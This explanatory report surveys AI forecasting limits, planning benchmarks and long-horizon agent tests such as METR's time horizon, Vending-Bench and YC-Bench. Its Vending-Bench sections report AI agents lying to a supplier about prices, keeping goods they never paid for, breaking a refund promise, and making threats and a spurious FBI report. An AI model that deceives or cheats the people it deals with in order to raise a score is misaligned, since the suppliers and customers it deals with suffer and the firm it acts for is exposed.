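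The uncertainty about a real strike comes partly from decisions that nobody has made yet and partly from things a forecaster could learn, such as how much money is in the strike fund. Forecasters' scores don't show how much comes from each. Even when a team is well calibrated, a better-informed forecaster might have been able to tell which of the events it gave a 70% chance would not happen.

History happens only once, so nobody can directly measure how far ahead events can be predicted. Tetlock and colleagues point out that we will never know whether the yearly risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller. Scientists can estimate the limit for weather by running a simulation many times with slightly different starting conditions and seeing when the results diverge. They find that forecasts become useless after about 15 days. No simulation of world politics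 is good enough to use this way.

### The 2010 comparison of markets and simple models

Without a direct measurement, people have looked for signs that extra effort stops paying off. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, compared prediction markets with simple statistical models on more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films. Their football model estimated the home team's chance of winning as

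0.58 + (*R*ₕ − *R*ₐ) / 2,

where 0.58 is how often home teams win, and *R*ₕ and *R*ₐ are the shares of their last 16 games that the home and away teams won. If the home team had won 12 of its last 16 games and the visitors 8, the model gave the home team a 70.5% chance. It ignored injuries, the weather and everything else that gamblers study.

The researchers measured accuracy by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. The simple model's error in predicting the final points difference was only 3% larger than the Las Vegas betting market's. In baseball, the market and the equivalent model had the same error to two decimal places. In forecasting films' opening-weekend revenue, a model that used only the number of screens and of web searches had about 6% more error than a prediction market. Goel and colleagues concluded that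 information has sharply diminishing returns and that there may be "rather severe limits to prediction".

Daniel Reeves, one of the study's authors, draws on it in AGI Friday when he predicts that over the next couple of years AI will be only slightly better than the best people at forecasting. He allows that this may not hold for an actual superintelligence.

The study is good evidence that a market with large sums at stake can predict little better than a simple model. It is weaker evidence of a limit on predictability, because the market and the model would also have had similar errors if both had lacked the same important information.

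Alexander replies that sport is a poor guide to politics because its organisers try to make it unpredictable. Leagues cap salaries and give weak teams the first choice of new players, since fewer people would watch if the same side always won. Goel and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection and looked separately at games between teams with winning records and teams with losing records. The market's advantage was still small, but those games were also played under rules designed to keep teams evenly matched.

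Alexander also points out that a 3% gain is less trivial than it sounds. A model given only which team was at home predicted the points difference with an average error of 14.5 points. Adding the teams' recent records reduced the error by 0.8 points, and adding the market reduced it by another 0.4. The market reduced the error half as much as information about which teams were playing and how good they were.

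His comparison with politics is less convincing. In football, the market's Brier score was only about 0.04 better than always saying 50%, while Metaculus's Pro Forecasters beat that rule by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. This shows that the Pros' questions are more predictable than football games, but many of them are easy, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. The 0.13 measures only what the Pros already know, so we can't use it to estimate how much more they could learn.

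### Alexander's estimates of the ceiling

To put a number on the room above the best people, Alexander uses a Metaculus scale on which always saying 50% scores about −20, Pro Forecasters 35 and perfect foresight 100. He puts Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters, at 40 to 50. He then makes three rough comparisons:

- If the best possible forecaster beat the best people by as much as the 2010 markets beat simple models, it would score 56.
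- If it beat Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beats ordinary professionals, it would score 65.
- If people were as far from perfect at forecasting as they are at chess, it would score about 85. Alexander assumes that top players are three pawns short of perfect play, and treats this as three times the gap between Samotsvety and the Pros.

He then imagines these forecasters looking at a market priced at 50% on an event that will in fact happen. Their average forecasts would be 54%, 56% and 62%.

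These gains are larger than they look. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster considers many questions priced at 50% and gives 64% to half of them and 36% to the rest. Of the events that happen, 64% will be ones to which she gave 64%, and 36% will be ones to which she gave 36%. Her average forecast for events that happen is therefore

0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36% ≈ 54%.

Even Alexander's lowest estimate describes someone who can sort events that look like coin flips into likely and unlikely ones. A trader with this skill could pay 50 cents for contracts worth 64 cents on average. An average of 62% would mean forecasts of roughly 75% and 25%.

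However, these estimates depend heavily on Samotsvety's score, which is uncertain. Alexander's second estimate starts with that score, which he puts at 50, and adds the 15-point gap between Samotsvety and the Pros. He based the 50 on the team's own account of its record, which he calls "something of an advertisement", and a reviewer told him that 40 was more realistic. With a score of 40, the gap would be only 5 points and the estimated ceiling 45. Similar changes reduce the other two estimates from 56 and 85 to about 47 and 55. Alexander also warns that some of his conversions were rough calculations done with help from AI.

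A deeper problem is that the gaps he compares are unrelated. The distance between a chess champion and perfect play depends on chess, and the distance between Samotsvety and the Pros depends on who joined each team. Neither gap can be used to estimate how much of next year's politics can be predicted now. All three comparisons also assume that some improvement on the best people is possible, so they can illustrate how useful it might be but can't show that it is possible.

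Other evidence suggests that forecasts can at least be more accurate than market prices. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* compared markets with teams of forecasters in a geopolitical tournament. The teams were more accurate once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the combined forecast for poor calibration. Their advantage was largest at the start of questions that stayed open for a long time. But these teams were people, so the result doesn't show how close the best human methods are to the limit of what can be predicted.

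### Scores that would favour each side

Metaculus's tournaments could distinguish a large AI advantage from a small one fairly soon. On questions where the human team says 50%, a forecaster who correctly sorted events into 64% and 36% groups would lead by about 4 points head-to-head, and one who correctly sorted them into 75% and 25% groups would lead by about 13. The spring 2026 result had a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so a 13-point lead would be obvious after one tournament, while a 4-point lead would take about three tournaments of the same size to confirm. Leads would be smaller on questions where the human team was already confident.

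If AI teams were ahead by 10 points or more through 2027, Alexander's view would look right. If their lead were still under 3 points in late 2028, even though models had kept improving at mathematics and programming, Reeves, Narayanan and Kapoor would have the better case. A lead of about 4 points would fit both Reeves's expectation of slightly superhuman forecasting and Alexander's lowest estimate.

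A plateau in forecasting accuracy would not by itself show why progress had stopped. If a system with private data or a new training method then did better, the earlier limit must have come from the models or their information. If very different systems all stopped at the same level, chance in the events themselves would be a more likely cause. Neither result would show how well AI predicts events years ahead. The next group of questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament resolves in 2030, but people, not AI systems, made those forecasts in 2022.

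### How a small edge adds up

Goel and colleagues doubted that an improvement of a few percentage points would matter much in politics or business, because important decisions are infrequent and a bad forecast is only one of many things that can go wrong. They accepted that small advantages can accumulate in betting and high-frequency trading.

A small edge in prediction is worth much more when it is applied to many decisions. Suppose a trader wins 54% of even-money bets and stakes 8% of her money each time, as the Kelly criterion recommends. After 10 bets she would typically have gained about 3%, which is easy to mistake for luck. After 100 she would have gained 38%, and after 1,000 she would have about 25 times her original money.

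A shipping firm that changes its routes every day could make a thousand decisions in under three years, so a slightly better forecaster might give it a large advantage over its rivals. A government that considers going to war once a decade would hardly notice the same improvement. The shipping firm would benefit only if its mistakes were mostly unrelated. If its AI system consistently underestimated the risk of strikes, the firm could send its whole fleet to the wrong ports at once.

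## Solving planning problems with many steps

A shipping firm that foresees a port strike still has to work out which ships to move and in what order. Researchers usually test this kind of planning with classical planning problems, whose exact rules let a program check every answer. In 2022 language models could rarely work out how to rearrange five blocks. By 2026 the strongest models solved about as many competition problems as specialised planning programs.

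### How a planning problem works

A classical planning problem has a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has conditions that must hold before it can be taken and effects that change the state. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if each action's conditions hold when it is taken and the goal holds at the end.

The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand holds one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose that C is on A, B is beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions:

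1. Lift C off A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Put B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Put A on B.

If the hand put A on B straight after step 2, it would achieve half of the goal but would have to take A off again before it could move B.

A search program finds the plan by trying actions. From the starting state only two are possible, lifting C and picking up B. The program works out the state each would lead to, then the actions possible from that state, and so on until it reaches the goal. Three blocks allow only 22 states, but ten blocks can form about 59 million arrangements, so good programs estimate how far each state is from the goal and explore the promising ones first. One classic way to estimate this distance is to assume that actions never undo anything. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, found that this estimate had an average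 correlation of 0.93 with the length of the shortest plan, on problems small enough to solve exhaustively.

A language model writes its plan as text and relies heavily on written reasoning beforehand. According to *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), GPT-5.4 could plan only about five steps ahead without written reasoning, or seven after seeing some examples.

Blocksworld is so common in textbooks and papers that a model might recall solutions instead of working them out. Kambhampati and colleagues tested for this by renaming the objects and actions. When Debnath and colleagues renamed more and more of the terms, a model's success rate fell from 67.5% to 40%. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its actions broke the rules or made no sense.

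A drop like this shows that familiar names were helping the model, but not that the model was only recalling, because people would also find the puzzle harder if "stack" became "xqv7".

### From near zero to the level of search programs

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues built *PlanBench* (2022), the test that shaped this debate. Even GPT-4 failed most of its Blocksworld tests. The problems had at most five blocks, but they aren't trivial for people. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) gives a preliminary human score of 70% for finding the shortest plan.

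In 2024, OpenAI's o1 did much better on planning problems than earlier models. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that it solved 97.8% of 600 Blocksworld problems. It solved 52.8% when the researchers replaced the problems' terms with unrelated words, and 37.3% when they used random strings, where earlier models had solved none. o1 was also slow, taking an average of 111 seconds on each random-string problem in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). The search program Fast Downward solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each.

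*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on harder problems. The researchers generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models could not use tools, and a separate program checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers gave LAMA, a popular search program, and two winners of the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, up to 30 minutes per problem.

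| System | Solved, original names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu is only 11 problems, and it depends on the mix of domains. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 problems about making sandwiches for children, compared with Scorpion Maidu's 23, but only 16 of the 45 about planetary rovers, compared with 31. With more rover problems and fewer sandwich problems, Scorpion Maidu would have led. The search programs also need far less computation, typically seconds on a single processor core.

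After renaming, GPT-4.1 solved no problems, while GPT-5 solved 26% fewer than before and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer. Recall could still explain some of that resilience. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, including the box-pushing game Sokoban, although every word had changed. But recognition doesn't seem to have helped much. The scores for each domain show that Gemini lost a net seven problems across the four domains it recognised and seven across the other four.

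Therefore, Kambhampati's 2024 claim that language models cannot plan by themselves no longer holds for problems of this kind. Their plans still need a separate check, because a model that fails may return a plausible plan with an illegal step, rather than running out of time as a search program does. Any valid plan counted as a success here, however long, and Corrêa and colleagues say that search programs still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest one.

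Models have also been bad at noticing that a goal is impossible. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) included ten problems without a solution among its 50. The models recognised these less than 10% of the time, although they almost never gave up on a problem that had a solution.

The same test compared writing a complete plan with acting one step at a time. The best setup solved 78% of the solvable problems when it wrote a complete plan, but no agent solved more than 40% when acting step by step through tools. Acting should have been no harder, because an agent could read the whole description, write a plan and then carry it out. But the agents mostly acted without checking the current state, and a single illegal action ended the attempt. The test used older models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so newer ones may do much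 better.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models break down once a puzzle gets complicated enough. One of their puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Models began to fail at seven or eight discs.

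The method for solving it is simple. To move *n* discs, move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disc to its destination, then move the other *n* − 1 on top of it. If *M*(*n*) is the number of moves, then

*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1.

In the Tower of Hanoi, eight discs take 255 moves, ten take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767. Someone can learn the method in a few minutes and still make a mistake while writing out 1,023 moves.

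*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that Apple had tested whether models could write out every move rather than whether they knew the method. At ten tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per move, the solution to the 15-disc puzzle would take more than 300,000 tokens, too many for the models of the time to produce in one answer. It also objected that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When the models were allowed to answer with a program that prints the moves, they solved the 15-disc puzzle with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens.

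Apple's researchers answered that output limits could not explain the collapse. They had left out puzzles with more than 12 discs, and the models made mistakes long before reaching the output limit. The first illegal or mistaken move typically came within about the first 100 moves with ten discs, and around move 40 with eight.

Apple was right about the output limits, at least for this puzzle, but the reply was right that a problem with a long solution isn't necessarily hard. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a fixed rule, so the player never has to choose between promising alternatives. Finding the shortest plan in Blocksworld does require such choices. The failures on the Tower of Hanoi show that the models of 2025 could not reliably write out every step of a long procedure, which has more to do with errors building up along the way than with planning. The program is only weak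 evidence that the models can plan, since many programming textbooks print one for this puzzle.

Later models can sometimes write out very long solutions. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a problem about lifts.

### Planning with code and search programs

A model that can run code can describe a planning problem in a formal language and have a search program find the plan, instead of searching for it itself. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026), every model tested fell to 20% accuracy or lower on problems with 30 blocks when it had to write the plan itself. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote only the formal description, its accuracy was still 100% at 100 blocks. Even Qwen2.5-Coder, a much weaker model without special training in reasoning, stayed above 70% up to 80 blocks this way.

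The search program guarantees a valid plan only for the problem as the model described it. If the model leaves out that a port is too shallow for one of the ships, the program may send the ship there. Such errors are unlikely in Blocksworld, where each sentence of the puzzle corresponds closely to a line of code, and more likely when the model works from a logistics manager's briefing.

Models can also improve the search programs. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026), language models wrote and refined rules for estimating the distance to a goal. On competition problems from domains not used to develop the rules, the best rules matched or beat those that experts had designed over decades.

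Testing a model without tools helps show what it can do by itself, but understates what an organisation can do with it. A firm that wants to reroute its fleet has no reason to stop the model from using a planning program that runs on an ordinary computer.

### Trips, meetings and other everyday constraints

Google's Natural Plan benchmark contains planning problems written in everyday language. In a trip problem, a model might have to find a two-week route through six cities that uses only direct flights and reaches Vienna in time for a wedding. The prompt lists every flight and date, so this is much the same kind of problem as stacking blocks. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) includes 3,600 Natural Plan problems (1,600 trips, 1,000 meeting plans and 1,000 calendars) in a test of agents that translate requests into formal planning language.

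Accuracy still falls as practical tasks get longer. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 87% of one-step tasks, 81% of two-step tasks and 64% of three-step tasks. If it had an independent 13% chance of failing at each step, it would complete three steps about 66% of the time, so the longer tasks may have been harder only because they had more steps. Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old, so these results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

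### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence, released *ARC-AGI-3*, a benchmark of 135 small puzzle games on a coloured grid. The agent gets no instructions, so before it can plan, it has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning.

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline. If people need *h* actions for a level and the agent needs *a*, it scores roughly

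(*h* / *a*)²,

with little or no bonus for beating the baseline. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as a person therefore gets 1%, which makes blind trial and error almost worthless. Later levels count for more.

When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out, people solved all the games while every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Eight months later, the best models scored close to 100%. The table combines the launch scores with later ones from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

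| Model | Date | Standard setup | Reasoning kept between moves | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.26% | – | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
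| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% | Faisal, ARC Prize |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, which the developer's software condenses when it gets too long. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepts such settings if they are available to all customers and were not made for the test. Those conditions would exclude programs built for particular games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which researchers had written a custom scaffold, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

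When its reasoning was kept, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The people were members of the public playing for the first time, and the median covers only those who finished the level. This is an easier standard than the second-best of ten players, which The Decoder described as the standard at launch. Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they tried.

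Developers may have trained their newer models on similar games, which could inflate scores even if the benchmark's own games never leaked. Claude Opus 5, released four months after the benchmark, scored far higher on it than earlier models. But on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, it only tied with two existing models, and on a game that combined rules in an unusual way it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though it can't show what data Anthropic used.

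Some of the early failures may also have come from difficulty with the pictures. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible in short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 0.37% on the original benchmark, but in the text versions people no longer had a clear advantage over models in the number of steps. This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers just five games and some spatial puzzles don't translate into text. Even so, the rise from under 1% to nearly 100% probably overstates how much planning itself improved.

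In another test, GPT-6 Astra could run code, and it wrote its own search programs. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program that found routes, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. The same approach works in Blocksworld, where the model describes the problem and a program searches for a plan, but here the model first had to discover the rules.

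### What fully specified problems leave out

ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed, predictable rules and closed-ended goals. Blocksworld is even more constrained, because the list of possible actions is complete and every effect is certain. A shipping firm facing a strike has no complete list of options. It could reroute its ships, hire lorries, pay the union more or tell its customers to wait, and part of a strategist's skill is thinking of an option that nobody has proposed.

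The effects of actions are uncertain too. If the firm diverts its fleet to a second port, the dockers there may strike in sympathy, so the plan depends on a conditional forecast, and models have been worse at these than at ordinary forecasts. The union may also change its demands in response, whereas the blocks in a planning puzzle don't react to the plan.

Someone also has to choose the goal. Delivering every cargo on time may cost more than the contracts are worth, and a promise that keeps customers happy this month may weaken the firm in next year's pay talks. No program can check such judgements the way it can check a six-step block plan, so a model can't reliably detect its mistakes before it acts. An agent in ARC-AGI-3 can test a button by pressing it, which uses only one action. A firm would risk more by cutting its dockers' pay to see how they react.

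## Keeping to a goal over long tasks

A shipping firm can have a good plan for a port strike and still carry it out badly. If the strike lasts for months, the firm has to manage thousands of bookings, payments and emails and keep track of which cargoes have already moved. Researchers test whether agents can keep to a goal for this long by giving them timed software tasks and simulated businesses to run. AI companies have also begun to publish records of how their agents perform in real work.

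### How errors add up

If an agent never repairs its errors and gets each step right with probability *p*, its chance of completing *n* steps, *p*ⁿ, falls to one half at

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693. The second agent would score only 0.9 percentage points higher on a test of single steps, but it can do tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that progress on short tests can seem to level off while models are still getting much better at long tasks.

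The formula doesn't hold when an agent can repair its errors. Suppose a shipping agent makes a mistake at 1% of its steps, but catches and corrects nine in ten of them by checking its bookings against the port's records. Only 0.1% of its steps then do lasting damage, so it gets as far as an agent that is ten times as accurate but never checks. This works only for mistakes that the agent can see and undo, such as booking the wrong berth, and not for a delay that has already let perishable goods spoil.

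The formula also assumes that an agent is as reliable after a mistake as before it. Sinha and colleagues found that this was false for many models. They gave each model a table with a number for each word, then named some of the words at every turn. The model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Accuracy per turn still fell as the run went on.

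To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong answers. The more mistakes the record contained, the more the model made next, even when the record's length stayed the same. Larger models had this problem too, probably because training rewards a model for continuing a text the way it began, and a text full of mistakes usually continues with more. Models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided the effect, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

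### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task AI can complete. The research group Epoch AI, in *METR Time Horizons*, explains how METR estimates it. METR times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, runs each model about eight times on every task, and fits a curve to the results. If a person needs time *t*, the model's chance of success is

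1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵝ),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* at 12 hours and *β* at 1, a model would succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon for each model, which is always shorter.

The hours in a 12-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and the model may finish much sooner. A task can take a person a long time because it is hard or because it has many steps, so the horizon measures a mixture of difficulty and length.

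*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates as 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. More recent trends suggest a doubling time of about four months.

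The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. GPT-5, released six months earlier, was estimated at 3 hours, so the estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 implies a doubling every three months. If the true figure were 5 hours, the doubling time would be about seven months, the same as the old trend, and if it were 66 hours, about six weeks. We therefore can't tell from one model's score whether progress has sped up.

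In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote that this looked much too conservative. She also explained that the estimates had become very noisy because the best models could do nearly all of METR's tasks, which left few failures to show where their limits were. METR (2026) reports that it measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

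In November METR added much longer tasks. The report on this update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. Some of them are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

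### Objections to the time horizon

The blogger ErnestScribbler reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) to test how much the results depend on the times people took to complete the tasks. METR averages the times of people who succeeded and ignores those who failed. Counting the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were faster or slower than average by as much as people typically differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's chart is better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how long a task they can do today.

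On the chart, how hard it is to increase by a given multiple depends on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI changes with the time it takes a human. Difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the tenfold gain from GPT-4 to o1 was in this easy stretch. The later gain from o1 to Opus 4.6 was outside it, so Fithian's correction makes recent progress look more impressive.

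In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic. He points out that METR itself acknowledges that a program can score every task automatically, that no other agents are involved, that resources are rarely scarce and that mistakes are rarely punished. He adds that the human sample was small and biased. For strategy, the missing features matter more than the sample, because a shipping firm in a strike, for example, has a limited fleet and an opponent, and may lose a customer for good over one late delivery. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR likewise warns that its tasks all came from software and research and that AI's abilities vary greatly between types of work.

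### The first Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether an agent can keep doing simple tasks for up to 2,000 messages. In the simulation, the agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine that costs $2 a day. It has to find suppliers, order goods by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash.

Each model ran five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock. In its best run it found that sales rose at weekends, and in its worst it sold nothing and ended with $476. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907. The one person who tried the task reached $844, but that is weak evidence about human ability because they got through only 67 simulated days in five hours of play. Claude's sales continued for 102 days on average.

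Every model had runs that went badly wrong, often because of a misunderstanding about deliveries. A supplier's email would give an expected delivery date, and the agent would try to restock the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but in one run Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed and announced that it was closing. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported a financial crime to the FBI, and later declared the business "metaphysically impossible". A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, accused a supplier of keeping its money and threatened legal action every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In another run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages writing that it was moving on to the next day without using the tool that would do so.

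These runs look like the effect that Sinha and colleagues measured, in which models make more mistakes when their history is already full of them, although Backlund and Petersson did not test for it. They tested whether the agents failed because they ran out of memory. The agents could see only the last 30,000 tokens of their history, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after it reached that limit, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's stopped 86 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory. Nine models are too few to rule out a link, but a lack of memory was not the main problem.

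### A full year of selling

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is harder. The agent again starts with $500 but has to run the machine for a full simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, a trusted supplier may go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent has better tools for taking notes and setting reminders. Its score is the money in its bank account at the end of the year.

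The table combines scores from Andon Labs' leaderboard, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Each score is an average over several runs.

| Developer | Final balance, from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro $5,478 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 $3,591; GPT-5.5 $7,524; GPT-5.6 Sol $9,619; GPT-6 Astra $15,515 |
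| Anthropic | Opus 4.6 $8,018; Opus 4.7 $10,937; Opus 5 $11,182; Opus 5.5 $9,235 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 $35; Grok 4.5 $3,887; Grok 4.6 $9,047; Grok 4.7 $10,537 |

The best score nearly tripled between Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, which led in late September 2026. According to Andon Labs, the top models in the second version use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse during the run. In the first version, on average, every model eventually stopped selling. The top models in the second version also tend to get good prices on their stock by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers.

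Newer models don't always earn more. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 made only $5,422. In a 2026 conference talk, also called *Vending-Bench*, Petersson reported that Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7. He linked the drop to Anthropic's statement that it had removed training meant to develop the model's business skills. If he is right, scores depend on business training as well as coherence, so a low score doesn't prove that a model lost track of its goal.

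Several articles compare these scores with $63,000, which Epoch AI describes as Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could reach. The estimate assumes profits of $206 a day for 302 days, and nobody has measured a person earning that much. GPT-6 Astra earned about a quarter of the $63,000. Andon Labs fits a straight line to the record scores, which rises by $822 a month. At that rate, models would need almost five more years to reach $63,000. If scores instead kept multiplying as they did between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, it would take a little over a year. Ten months of record scores are not enough to tell which is more likely.

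A high balance also doesn't show that an agent ran the business acceptably. Opus 5.5 lied to a new supplier about its previous distributor's prices, multiplying the real ones by about 0.79. GPT-6 Sol, which made $14,428, kept goods it had never paid for. Opus 4.6 promised a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then decided not to pay it. The instructions said that only the bank balance would count, so these agents kept to their goal consistently, but a real firm that behaved this way could lose its suppliers or end up in court. Lying wasn't necessary for a high score, since Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra, the top model, never lied.

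### Startups and online shops

Other simulated businesses show more precisely where agents go wrong. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues), an agent runs a startup for a year with $200,000, choosing contracts and assigning employees to them. The agent can no longer see older messages, so it can remember them only by writing notes. Roughly a third of the work on offer comes from clients who add to it after the agent accepts.

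Only three of the 12 models consistently finished with more money than they started with. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million, GLM-5 $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 $1 million. Using the notes was the strongest predictor of success. Bad clients caused 47% of the bankruptcies. The top three models spotted these clients and wrote down rules for avoiding them, but two-thirds of all runs contained no such rule.

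However, models didn't always follow the rules they wrote down. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rule in its notes to do one task at a time, but it averaged 7.2 at once. Grok 4.20 Beta diagnosed its problems accurately but did nothing about them. These models had the right plan but didn't follow it, so better planning would not have helped. All of them are now at least one generation old.

YC-Bench has no human score, but *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with three people who had never run an online shop. Each started with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit, and could list up to 50 products at a time. Orders gave quick information about demand, but refunds and bad reviews came later, so the shopkeeper had to connect them with earlier decisions. The researchers tested eight models with a minimal scaffold, ReAct, and a fuller one, Hermes, which adds memory, planning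 and the ability to run code.

| Shopkeeper | Final assets, thousand yuan | Orders | Profit margin | Activity in the least active 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 217.6 | 9,442 | 35.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59.5 | 1,929 | 46.9% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52.9 | 3,251 | 40.2% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40.9 | 996 | 51.3% | 99.4% |
| Fixed rules | 24.5 | 1,605 | 40.3% | 100% |

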